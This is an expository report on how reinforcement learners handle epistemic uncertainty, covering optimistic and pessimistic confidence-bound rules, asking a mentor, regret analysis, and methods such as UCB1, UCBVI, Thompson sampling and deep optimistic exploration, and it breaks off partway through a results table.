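# Optimism, pessimism and asking an expert: three ways a reinforcement learner can handle what it does not know

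## One uncertain choice and three ways to respond

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program makes a series of decisions and learns from how they turn out. It might learn chess by playing it, or learn which treatment to recommend from what happened to earlier patients. The learner has to act before it knows what all its actions lead to. When it knows little about an action, it can try the action to find out, which researchers call optimism, or avoid it, which they call pessimism. It can also ask someone who knows better. Each response is sensible in some situations and harmful in others, and much of the theory is about how to tell those situations apart.

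### Agents, states and values

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes an *agent*, which makes the decisions, interacting with an *environment*, which is everything outside the agent. At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as the position of a car or the health of a patient. It chooses an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number measuring how good the immediate result was) and moves to a new state. Its *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

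The usual mathematical model of this is the *Markov decision process*. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state from a given state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that once the agent knows its current state, knowing how it got there doesn't help it further in predicting what comes next. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In an example of Murphy's with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it takes 15 steps to reach, and 0.84 if it takes 17.

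The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows that policy:

V(s) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), starting from state s.

An action also has a value, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest value from every state. The agent can compute an optimal policy if it knows all the probabilities and rewards, and reinforcement learning is for when it doesn't know them.

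Most of the ideas already appear when there is only one state, although ignorance causes more trouble over long sequences of states, because an early mistake changes which states the agent gets to see. Researchers call the one-state case a *bandit*, after the slot machine that takes a gambler's money. In a row of slot machines with different payout rates, each machine is an *arm*, each action is a pull of one arm, and an arm's value is its mean reward. The gambler sees what the chosen machine paid but never learns what the others would have paid. Practical versions usually add context. Murphy's examples are a website that picks an advertisement to suit the page and a doctor who picks a treatment to suit the patient.

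### Chance, ignorance and where the data come from

A gambler might not know what the next pull will bring for two different reasons. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but could look up the word in a dictionary, while nothing would tell them the result of the toss in advance. Uncertainty about the toss is *aleatoric*, which means it comes from randomness in the environment itself. Uncertainty about the word is *epistemic*, which means it comes from a lack of data and more data would reduce it.

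A learner can be very unsure of the next outcome and still have almost no epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce. A gambler who has watched a million pulls of a slot machine, half of which paid out, can't predict the next pull but has almost nothing left to learn about the machine. Optimism, pessimism and asking an expert are all responses to epistemic uncertainty.

How much the agent can reduce its uncertainty depends on where its data come from. In *online* learning, the agent's own actions produce the data, so each pull gives it both a reward and information, and the best arm for one may be a poor choice for the other. The usual measure of success is *cumulative regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with always following a better policy, normally the optimal one. If the best arm has an average reward of 0.70 and the agent spends 1,000 rounds on an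 arm that averages 0.60, its cumulative regret is 100.

In *offline* learning, the agent has a fixed set of records and cannot add to them. The records come from an earlier policy that the agent did not choose, called the *behaviour policy*. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that most real problems are of this kind, since experimenting in the real setting is often unsafe, illegal or expensive. A hospital, for example, has years of notes on intensive care but cannot try out treatments at random to fill the gaps in them. An offline agent is judged only on the policy it delivers at the end, by its *final-policy suboptimality*, which is how much worse that policy is than the optimal one. An agent that recommends the 0.60 arm when a 0.70 arm exists has a suboptimality of 0.10. How well it can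 do depends on *coverage*, which is how well the records include the states and actions that a good policy would visit.

### Three arms

Suppose there are three arms, and each pull either succeeds (reward 1) or fails (reward 0). The results so far look like this.

| Arm | Successes | Mean | Width, 1/√n | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 of 400 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
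| B | 16 of 25 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The *confidence width* is how far the observed mean may plausibly lie from the true one. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trials, because averaging partly cancels independent errors. A single success-or-failure reward has a standard deviation of at most 1/2, so the average of n rewards has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). A width of 1/√n therefore allows for at least two standard deviations on either side. Halving the width takes four times as many trials.

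Published algorithms multiply 1/√n by a factor that depends on how sure one wants to be. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses √(2 log(k/δ)), where k is the number of arms and δ is the accepted chance that at least one interval misses the true value. For three arms and a 5% chance, the factor is about 2.9, and half of that is enough when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Plain 1/√n keeps the arithmetic simple here. Including the factor wouldn't change which arm each learner below tries first, but the optimistic learner would need to pull its first arm more times before switching.

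The obvious arm to pull is B, which has the highest mean. Researchers call this the *greedy* choice. Its known weakness is that an average over very few trials is easily too high, and choosing the highest average tends to select these overestimates. Chen and colleagues give an example with two arms whose true means are 1 and 0, where the records contain only one trial of the bad arm and the rest are of the good one. The good arm's average falls below 1 half the time, and the bad arm's one noisy result is 1 or more at least 15% of the time. When both happen, the greedy learner picks the bad arm, so its expected loss is at least 0.075 no matter how many records of the good arm it has.

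A pessimistic learner compares the lower bounds and picks A, at 0.55. This rule is called the *lower confidence bound*, or LCB. A may well not be the best arm, but its true mean is unlikely to be much below 0.55, whereas B's could plausibly be 0.44 and C's could be almost anything. The rule does not penalize gambles as such, because the width of the interval depends on the number of trials and not on how much the payouts vary. After a million trials, an arm that pays 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin ranks level with an arm that always pays 0.5.

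An optimistic learner compares the upper bounds and picks C, whose bound is the highest at 1.00. This rule is called *upper confidence bound*, or UCB. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that an arm can have a high upper bound because it has given high rewards or because the agent has hardly tried it, and that both are reasons to pull it. C has the lowest mean of the three, so its upper bound is the highest only because its interval is the widest.

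When learning online, the optimistic learner soon corrects that choice. Suppose the next six pulls of C alternate between success and failure, starting with a success. C then has 5 successes in 10 pulls, its width has fallen to 0.32 and its upper bound to 0.82, so the optimistic learner switches to B, whose upper bound is still 0.84. The pessimistic learner doesn't correct itself this way, because each pull of A narrows A's interval and leaves those of B and C unchanged. If A's average holds up, it can keep pulling A forever without learning that B is better.

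### One rule with a dial

Greedy, pessimistic and optimistic learners are all following the same rule with a different setting. Xiao and colleagues write it as an index: for each arm, compute

mean + α/√n

and pull the arm with the highest result. With α at zero the rule is greedy, with α negative it is pessimistic, and with α positive it is optimistic. In the example, α = −1 gives the lower bounds in the table and α = 1 the upper ones.

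The size of α matters as well as its sign. The rule picks A when α is below about −0.27, C when α is above about 0.47, and B in between, so a slightly pessimistic learner and a slightly optimistic one both make the greedy choice, B. If A's lower bound had been above the upper bounds of B and C, the rule would have picked A for every α between −1 and 1.

We can't tell from the table which setting is right, because that depends on the true means, which are unknown. Xiao and colleagues work out what kind of records suits each rule when the agent has to make a single, final choice. LCB does well when the records contain many trials of at least one good arm, while UCB does well when they contain many trials of every arm worse than some good one, so that only good arms remain uncertain. Someone who believes that the earlier decision-maker mostly knew which arms were good, and pulled A 400 times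 for that reason, has some grounds for pessimism.

The choice also depends on how many pulls the learner has left. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) summarises earlier work as favouring optimism online and pessimism offline, then studies a learner that starts with records and goes on to interact. If that learner has one pull left, the optimistic rule uses it on C and gains information the learner will never use. If it has 10,000 pulls left, trying C a few times barely affects its total reward, while missing a better arm could reduce that total a great deal. This example shows why α should change sign with the number of pulls left, though proving it takes more mathematics.

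### Asking

Whatever α is, the index uses only the agent's own trials and records. A fourth learner looks at the same three arms and asks a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that can choose or demonstrate an action. Each request is a *query*. Suppose the arms are treatments, and the mentor is a doctor who has used all of them for years and recommends B. The agent now knows what the doctor would do, but it has observed no new results from B, and the advice is only as good as the doctor's judgement. A mentor is called an *expert* only if its choices are close to optimal. Each query also takes the doctor's time or other resources, and an agent that asked at every step would learn nothing it could use alone.

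The case for asking is clearest when mistakes are permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate it with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. Each action might lead to Heaven, which is a reason to try it, or to Hell, which is a reason to avoid it. Adjusting α does not help, because the agent knows equally little about both actions and any α treats them alike. In their setting, the agent can ask a mentor at any step what the mentor would do in that state. They measure the agent's regret against the mentor, who need not be optimal, and they want the agent to ask less and less often over time.

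Offline learners have a related problem, which shows that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty needs a qualification. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two places and a hidden coin. The labels at the first place are random and unrelated to the coin, while the label at the second shows which way the coin landed. A learner that gets all its data from the first place is still at fifty-fifty about the second after a million observations, though a single look at the second would settle it. This uncertainty is ignorance and not chance, yet more data of the same kind will never reduce it.

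Young is writing about prediction, and a mentor gives a recommendation rather than an observation, so the theorem does not transfer directly, but the same problem arises. If a hospital has never used treatment C, another decade of its records will contain no evidence about C. An online learner can solve this by trying C, provided that doing so is not disastrous, but a mentor may be the only other source of information for an offline learner, which cannot try C.

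An agent also needs a way to tell when it should ask. The count n, which sets the width, can be used for this too. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that use epistemic uncertainty to decide whether an agent needs guidance, and one simple way to estimate that uncertainty is to count how often the agent has visited a state. Agents built on language models already ask questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. When such a question is about what the user wants, the agent cannot answer it through its own trials, such as by running the code again.

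The three-arm example doesn't show which α is right, which depends on how the agent got its data, how long it will go on acting and whether it can recover from a mistake. It also doesn't show when no α is good enough, so that the agent does better to give up some reward to ask an expert.

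## Why the exploration bonus changes sign

In the rule mean + α/√n, researchers call the second term an *exploration bonus* when it is positive and a *penalty* when it is negative. Its size is the same confidence width in both cases. Whether the learner should add or subtract this width depends largely on what it can still do with the result of its next action.

### Trying C while there is time to use the answer

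Suppose arm A always pays 0.6. Arm C has a fixed payout, which is 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 0.4 otherwise, and a single trial reveals which.

If there is one round left, C pays 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5 on average, so A is better. If there are T rounds left, the learner can try C once and then keep whichever arm pays more. The first round brings 0.5 on average. Each later round brings 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 0.6 otherwise, an average of 0.66. The total is

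0.5 + 0.66(T − 1) = 0.66T − 0.16,

against 0.6T for always pulling A. With two rounds left, trying C is slightly worse (1.16 against 1.20). With three it is slightly better (1.82 against 1.80), and with 100 it is clearly better (65.84 against 60).

The trial lowers expected reward by 0.1 once and raises it by 0.06 in every later round, so enough rounds can make up for poor odds. If C had only a 1% chance of being good, the trial would lose 0.195 and gain 0.003 in each later round, which would still be a net gain with 67 or more rounds.

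A learner that knew these probabilities could calculate the best plan without using optimism or pessimism. The two rules are for a learner that has only an interval, and knows that the reward from C is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9. Such a learner tries C under the optimistic rule and stays with A under the pessimistic one. By trying C, it can lose at most 0.2 in total, because it goes back to A if C turns out badly. By staying with A, it loses 0.3 in every round if C is good, or 30 over 100 rounds.

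With one round left, the learner can lose at most 0.2 by choosing C and 0.3 by choosing A. C is still the safer choice by that measure, although A has the higher guaranteed payment. A short horizon therefore removes the reason for a bonus but does not justify a penalty. The case for a penalty depends on which arms the data cover.

### What each rule can lose

Suppose a learner chooses among K arms, each with an interval that extends one width either side of its observed mean, and every interval contains its arm's true mean. How far can the learner fall short of the best arm in one round?

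For the optimistic learner, Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a very short proof. The best arm's true mean is no higher than its upper bound. That upper bound is no higher than the chosen arm's, or the learner would have chosen the best arm instead. So

true(best) − true(chosen) ≤ upper(chosen) − true(chosen) ≤ upper(chosen) − lower(chosen),

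and the optimistic learner loses at most twice the width of the arm it *chose*.

The pessimistic learner's chosen arm has a true mean at least as high as its lower bound, which in turn is at least as high as the best arm's lower bound. So

true(best) − true(chosen) ≤ true(best) − lower(chosen) ≤ true(best) − lower(best),

and the pessimistic learner loses at most twice the width of the *best* arm. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) contains the same argument for whole policies.

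In the earlier table of three arms, the optimistic learner picks C and could lose up to 1.00 by this bound. The pessimistic learner picks A, and its bound is 0.40 if B is the best arm and 1.00 if C is. Both guarantees are weak for a single round with so little data. The two rules differ in how the widths change afterwards.

Online, each pull narrows the interval of the arm that the learner chose, and that is the width in the optimistic learner's bound. After n pulls the width is c/√n, where c depends on how sure one wants to be, so the next pull of that arm costs at most 2c/√n. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is less than 2√n. An arm with n pulls therefore costs less than 4c√n altogether, plus at most 1 for its first pull, when it has no interval yet. The total over K arms is largest when the T pulls are spread equally, and then it is

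K × 4c√(T/K) = 4c√(KT).

With three arms and c = 1, that comes to about 690 over 10,000 rounds (0.07 a round) and about 6,900 over a million rounds (0.007 a round). In a full proof, c must grow slowly with T so that all the intervals hold in all the rounds at once. Foster and Rakhlin's bound has order √(KT log(KT/δ)), where δ is the accepted chance that some interval fails. They also show that no algorithm can beat the order √(KT) on every problem.

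The pessimistic learner's bound shrinks only if the learner pulls the best arm, which it may never do, as in the three-arm example. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, one action always pays 1/2 and the other pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A greedy learner tries each once. If the better action pays 0, which happens a quarter of the time, the learner never tries it again and loses 1/4 on average in every later round. A pessimistic learner gets stuck in the same way. An optimistic learner with c = 1 returns to the better action by the time the other has had five pulls, because the better action's upper bound stays at 1.00 while the other's falls to 0.95.

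In offline learning, the existing records determine the width of every confidence interval. Suppose they contain a million trials of a good arm, with a mean reward of 0.90, and a single failed trial of an arm that never gives a reward. The upper bounds are 0.901 and 1.00, so the optimistic learner recommends the worthless arm, and it can't collect more data to correct the mistake. The pessimistic learner's choice is at most 0.002 worse than the best arm. This guarantee holds however poorly the records cover the bad arms, as long as they cover the best one well.

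When the records contain very few trials of the best arm, the pessimistic guarantee is very weak and optimism can do better. If every bad arm has a narrow interval, the optimistic learner either picks the best arm and loses nothing, or picks a bad arm and loses little because that arm's interval is narrow. This explains why Xiao and colleagues found that optimism suits records with many trials of every bad arm.

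### The same argument over many steps

In a problem with several steps, the learner estimates the value of each action in each state by working backwards from the last step. In the online and offline methods that Chen and colleagues analyse, the estimate has the same form:

estimate = reward + average estimated value of the next state ± width.

The offline method subtracts the width that the online method adds. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes its offline penalty as the online bonus with its sign flipped. The width now has to cover uncertainty about where an action leads. In the simplest version, it is proportional to H/√n, where H is the number of steps and n is the number of times the data contain that action in that state. It grows with H because a mistake about the next state can affect all the reward that follows.

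To compare the learned policy with the optimal one, define the error *e* of an estimate as what the estimate would have been with the true probabilities and no bonus or penalty, minus what it is. Now compare both policies with the learner's estimated value of the starting state:

- The learned policy's true value differs from that estimate by exactly the sum of *e* along the learned policy's path.
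- The optimal policy's true value exceeds that estimate by at most the sum of *e* along the optimal policy's path, because the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate, and the optimal action's estimate can't be higher than that.

Subtracting one from the other gives

loss ≤ (sum of *e* along the optimal policy's path) − (sum of *e* along the learned policy's path),

where each sum is an average over the paths that the policy might take. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) obtains both the optimistic and the pessimistic guarantee from this inequality. If the learner subtracts the width, then *e* lies between 0 and twice the width everywhere, as Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, spell out. The second sum can then only reduce the loss, so the learner loses at most twice the sum of the widths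 along the *optimal* policy's path. If the learner adds the width, *e* is never positive, the first sum can only reduce the loss, and the learner loses at most twice the sum of the widths along its *own* path. With one step, these are the two bounds for arms.

An online agent collects data along the path it follows, which is where its uncertainty could reduce its reward. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses this to bound an optimistic agent's regret in each attempt at the task by the errors along that path. For an offline learner, the optimal path and the records are both fixed. If that path has ten steps and the width at each is 0.05, the pessimistic learner loses at most 1.0 in total, even if the records don't cover the rest of the environment. If the records miss even one step of the path, this bound can become much looser, because the width at that step could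 be as large as all the remaining reward.

Both proofs discard half of the inequality, which can be wasteful. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* studies problems where a small error in the estimates changes the policy's path only slightly. The two sums then nearly cancel, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. With linear estimates and no bonus or penalty, the final policy's loss can fall like 1/n instead of 1/√n, and online regret can grow like log T instead of √T. The smoothness this requires rules out some of the hard cases behind the standard lower bounds, so the result doesn't contradict those bounds. The need for a bonus or a penalty therefore depends partly on how abruptly a wrong estimate can change what the agent does.

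### Why the largest estimate misleads

Jin and colleagues turn the inequality into an exact equation by splitting the loss into three parts. The first, *spurious correlation*, comes from errors along the learned policy's path. The second, *intrinsic uncertainty*, comes from errors along the optimal policy's path. The third, *optimisation error*, comes from failing to pick the action that the learner's own estimates rank highest, so it adds nothing to the loss if the learner always picks that action.

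The first part causes most of the trouble offline. The optimal policy depends on the environment, not on the data, so in a bandit the error in the optimal arm's observed mean averages zero. The learner, however, chooses its arm using the same data that produced the errors, and the greedy rule tends to select arms whose means are overestimated. Its choice is therefore correlated with the error, and the chosen arm's error doesn't average zero.

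For example, suppose ten arms all have a true mean of 0 and each reward has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. After one trial of each arm, every estimate is right on average, yet the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. After 100 trials of each, it averages 0.15. If nine of the arms have so many trials that their estimates are practically exact, and the tenth has only one, the largest estimate still averages about 0.40, and more data on the nine won't reduce it. The choice of arm doesn't affect the expected reward here, since all ten are equally good, but it did in Chen and colleagues' earlier example, where the arm with a single trial was the worse of two.

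Over many steps, this can happen even when the rewards are not random. Deng and colleagues imagine a society where people are equally likely to start in a good or a bad state, good deeds make a good state more likely later, and everyone who ends in a good state gets the same high return. Most people behave well, but a few behave badly and still end in a good state by luck. A robot that learns from a limited sample of these lives, and ignores how few of them involved bad behaviour, could conclude that behaving badly leads to high returns.

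Subtracting the width removes this danger, because the first part of the loss can't be positive anymore. But the estimates for the optimal policy, which were right on average in the bandit case, are now too low by up to twice the width. Adding the width makes the original problem worse, because it raises the estimates of the very actions the learner has the least data about. This works for an online learner because it then takes those actions, and the results bring the estimates down.

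### When mistakes during learning are free

The online half of the summary "optimism online, pessimism offline" assumes that rewards lost while learning count, but in some problems they don't. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the participants are patients, so every poor choice matters. A cosmetics company testing several formulas for a cream cares only about the one it eventually sells. In the second case, called *pure exploration*, the learner may try any arms it likes within a budget of n pulls, and then recommends one. Its *simple regret* is the gap in expected reward between the best arm and the one it recommends, which is the final-policy suboptimality of a bandit learner.

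Bubeck and colleagues prove that cumulative and simple regret pull against each other. Suppose an algorithm keeps its cumulative regret after n pulls to at most order ε(n) on every problem. Then for any three or more success-or-failure arms with different means, all below 1, there is an order of the arms for which its expected simple regret is at least

(Δ/2) × e^(−Dε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and D is a constant that depends on the arms. Good optimistic algorithms keep cumulative regret to order log n on any fixed problem. Putting log n in place of ε(n) gives a power of n, so their simple regret can't fall faster than that. If the learner simply pulls all the arms equally often and recommends the one with the highest mean, its simple regret falls exponentially.

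An optimistic learner soon stops pulling an arm that looks bad, and the best arm can look bad by chance. An arm that succeeds half the time fails on all of its first m pulls with probability (1/2)^m. If the learner gives that arm only about log n of its n pulls, this probability shrinks like a power of n, whereas it shrinks exponentially in n if every arm gets an equal share of the pulls regardless of results.

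Optimism can still be a good way to explore. With three arms, a best arm ahead of the others by 0.1 and 30,000 pulls, Bubeck and colleagues' bound on simple regret is about 0.00000003 for one version of the optimistic rule. The bound for equal pulls is far smaller, but the difference is too small to matter in practice. With small or moderate budgets, the optimistic rule can do better, because equal pulls waste trials on obviously poor arms. In the worst case over all problems with K arms and n pulls, both methods are within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate, √(K/n). *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes Successive Rejects, a method designed for this task. It divides the budget into K − 1 phases and drops the arm with the lowest mean after each.

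Even a learner that explores optimistically should drop the bonus when it makes its recommendation, because it won't use any more information after that. Bubeck and colleagues explore with the optimistic rule, then recommend the arm pulled most often. If every arm has been pulled equally often, the confidence intervals all have the same width, so the greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules recommend the same arm.

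In most problems with many steps, the agent can't simply try every action equally often in every state, because it has to reach a state before it can try anything there. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020) therefore adapts an optimistic algorithm to finding a good policy when mistakes during learning don't count against the agent. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes *reward-free exploration*, where the agent gathers a dataset before anyone has specified the reward. The agent then has no estimated reward to be optimistic about, but a bonus for uncertainty alone can still guide it to states it has rarely visited.

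So whether a bonus is justified depends on whether the learner can still use new information and whether its mistakes count while it gathers that information, not just on whether it is online. In the example with arms A and C, suppose the first pull is a free test and only one round counts afterwards. Testing C then yields 0.66 on average, compared with 0.60 for A. When the test itself counted, it was worthwhile only if at least two rounds followed. Now suppose A and C are treatments in a four-year programme and results take five years to arrive. Each patient given C lowers the expected total by 0.1, and the programme ends before anyone can use the results.

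## Optimism in online learning, and the mistakes it cannot undo

An optimistic learner needs a bonus of the right size. With too small a bonus it can abandon the best arm after a few unlucky pulls, and with too large a bonus it wastes pulls on bad arms. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, give a simple rule for rewards between 0 and 1, called UCB1. The learner pulls every arm once, then always pulls the arm with the highest value of

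mean + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of pulls of that arm and t is the number of pulls of all arms so far. While the learner ignores an arm, n stays the same and ln t keeps rising, so the arm's bonus slowly grows until the learner tries it again.

In the earlier table of three arms, t is 429 and the upper bounds are 0.77 for A, 1.34 for B and 2.24 for C. The learner starts with C, as before, but if C keeps succeeding half the time, the learner switches to B after pulling C about 18 times in total.

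Suppose an arm's mean is lower than the best arm's by a gap Δ. UCB1 pulls that arm only if the best arm's upper bound is below its true mean, the worse arm's observed mean is too high by more than its bonus, or the worse arm's bonus is still more than Δ/2. The first two conditions are so rare that they add only a constant to the expected number of pulls. The bonus falls to Δ/2 after 8 ln T / Δ² pulls, where T is the total number of rounds. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds about 8 ln T / Δ in total. For a gap of 0.3, that is about 246 over 10,000 rounds and 368 over a million.

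A cruder method, *ε-greedy*, pulls a random arm with probability ε and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest mean so far. If ε is constant, regret grows in proportion to T, but Auer and colleagues prove that it grows only logarithmically if ε falls like 1/t at a suitable rate. In their experiments with two and ten arms, a well-tuned ε-greedy learner almost always did best, but its performance fell rapidly when the tuning was off. A refined version of UCB1 did about as well in most cases without any tuning, so optimism needs less advance knowledge of the problem.

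### Value iteration with a bonus

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to problems with many steps. Their algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), works in *episodes* of H steps, with S possible states and A possible actions. Before each episode, it goes through these steps:

1. For every state and action, count the past trials n and estimate how often each next state follows.
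2. Start at the last step of the episode and work backwards, estimating the value of each action with the earlier formula and adding the width as a bonus.
3. Cut any estimate above H down to H, since each reward is at most 1, and give every untried action the value H. Never let an estimate rise above its value in the previous episode.
4. Take the highest estimate among the actions as the value of the state, then move back one step.

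During the episode, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. The simpler of the two bonuses in the paper is

7HL/√n, where L = ln(5SAT/δ),

T is the total number of steps over all episodes and δ is the accepted chance of failure.

Because the algorithm works backwards, a bonus at the end of a route also raises the estimates at its beginning. Suppose a corridor takes three steps, each with a bonus of 0.1, and ends at a rarely tried action with a bonus of 2. The agent has found no reward there, but its estimate for entering the corridor is 2.3. Another route gives a reward of 1 and has bonuses totalling 0.4, so its estimate is 1.4. The agent enters the corridor because of its uncertainty about an action three steps away. Once it has tried that action four times as often and still found no reward, the action's bonus has halved to 1 and the corridor's estimate is at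 most 1.3, so the agent returns to the other route.

With this bonus, regret grows like H√(SAT), apart from logarithmic factors, once T is large. The rate for bandits was √(KT), so each state-action pair counts much like an arm. The bonus is larger than necessary because it allows the next state's value to be anything from 0 to H. Azar and colleagues' refined bonus uses the estimated variance of that value instead. Over an episode, these variances add up to no more than the variance of the total reward, which is at most of order H². The average variance per step is therefore at most of order H, which corresponds to a standard deviation of √H instead of H. Regret then grows like √(HSAT), which no algorithm can improve on by more than logarithmic factors. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the same √H reduction for problems whose probabilities differ from step to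 step.

These rates describe very long runs. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, Azar and colleagues prove the better rate only for runs of at least 32 million steps. The simple bonus is also very large. For a million steps and a 5% chance of failure, it is about 1,600/√n after n trials of an action in a state, so it stays above the cap of 10 until n reaches about 25,000. A million steps divided equally among the 80 state-action pairs gives only 12,500 trials each. The proof shows how regret grows, but anyone using the method would want a much smaller multiplier in the bonus.

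### Exploring without a bonus

*Thompson sampling* replaces the bonus with a random draw. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true mean, draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes applications from product recommendation to finding shortest paths.

In the three-arm example, suppose the learner starts out believing that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After the results in the table, its draw for B is the highest about half the time, and its draws for A and C are each the highest about a quarter of the time. Its chance of pulling an arm therefore equals the probability it assigns to that arm being the best. It pulls C this often because C's distribution is wide, and it pulls C less as more results come in. *Further Optimal Regret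 Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives a worst-case regret of order √(NT ln T) for N arms, which is close to the optimistic rate.

For problems with many steps, *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) analyses PSRL, a method in which the agent draws one complete environment from its beliefs at the start of each episode and follows the best policy for that environment until the episode ends. An agent that drew a new environment at every step might never reach the end of the corridor. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, report that PSRL performs far better in simulations than UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm. They argue that optimistic algorithms have to give up some statistical efficiency to keep the computation manageable, whereas PSRL only has to solve one sampled environment. PSRL's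 early guarantees were weaker in one respect, since they held on average over the agent's prior beliefs and not for every environment.

Newer optimistic methods have done better in such comparisons. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, change how the agent combines reward and uncertainty. A bonus is added to the estimated reward even when that estimate is itself unreliable. In their method, the estimated reward counts for less the more uncertain it is:

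(1 − P) × estimated reward + P × uncertainty,

where P is the present uncertainty as a share of its maximum. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.9 out of 1, and a single trial gave a reward of either 0.8 or 0.2. With a plain bonus the totals would be 1.7 and 1.1, so that one result would make a difference of 0.6. With Ma and Lee's formula they are 0.89 and 0.83.

On Chain, a small test problem with random transitions, Ma and Lee's agent earned an average of 3,473 in 1,000 steps, against 3,158 for PSRL and 3,078 for an agent with no bonus. On Loop, whose transitions are not random, the scores were 395, 377 and 233, in the same order. However, an older method with a count-based bonus had already reached 3,462 on Chain, so these two tests are better evidence for having some bonus than for the new formula. Ma and Lee also prove that their agent can fail when it is confident in a wrong prior, using a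 two-armed bandit where it starts with very low uncertainty and is likely to keep pulling the worse arm.

### Optimism with neural networks

A robot that never sees exactly the same state twice gains little from counting trials. It estimates values with a neural network and needs another way to measure its uncertainty. One approach adds a fixed random function to the network's output and trains the network to cancel that function wherever there are data, so any remainder indicates an unfamiliar state.

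Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, find three ways in which this goes wrong:

- The network can cancel the random function in places where it has no data, so the uncertainty disappears too early. They choose random functions that vary over a set distance, which leaves more uncertainty far from the data.
- The network learns each value partly from its own estimate for the next state, so the random function leaks into the estimated rewards as noise. They train the estimates of reward and uncertainty separately.
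- The unfamiliar states change as the agent explores, and a network that has trained for a long time can lose its ability to adapt. In a U-shaped maze, more and more of its neurons became inactive and exploration stalled. Moving the weights part of the way back to random values at regular intervals kept the agent exploring.

Their algorithm, DEVOTE, combines the three remedies. In tests without reward, it visited more of a spiral maze and more of a simulated robot's possible speeds than the four methods they compared it with, and it matched the best of them on a third task. Thompson sampling did well in the maze but helped little elsewhere. Another method, which rewards the agent for finding states where a network predicts badly, failed in the maze but helped on the other two tasks. The results are averages over five runs, and there is no proof that the uncertainty estimates are accurate.

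Online learners that use neural networks also have a reason to be pessimistic. The overestimates that mislead a greedy learner feed into the network's estimates for earlier states, which can make training unstable. TD3, a widely used online algorithm, therefore trains two value networks and learns from the lower of their estimates, even though its agent can try any action.

In *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues test whether optimism or pessimism is best throughout training. Their agent, TOP, estimates values as the mean of two networks' estimates plus β times their disagreement. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm sets β to −1 or 0, favouring a setting if the total reward rises after using it. They call β = 0 optimistic because the mean tends to be too high. In this report's terms, that setting is greedy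 because it ignores the disagreement. The experiment therefore compares pessimism with no pessimism, and does not test a bonus for uncertainty (β > 0).

The table gives average rewards over ten runs of a million steps each on simulated robots learning to move. OAC explores using an upper bound but learns its values from a lower bound. "Distributional TD3" predicts the whole range of possible rewards, as TOP does, but is always pessimistic.

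| Task | TD3 | OAC | Distributional TD3 | TOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,723 | 11,170 | 13,144 |
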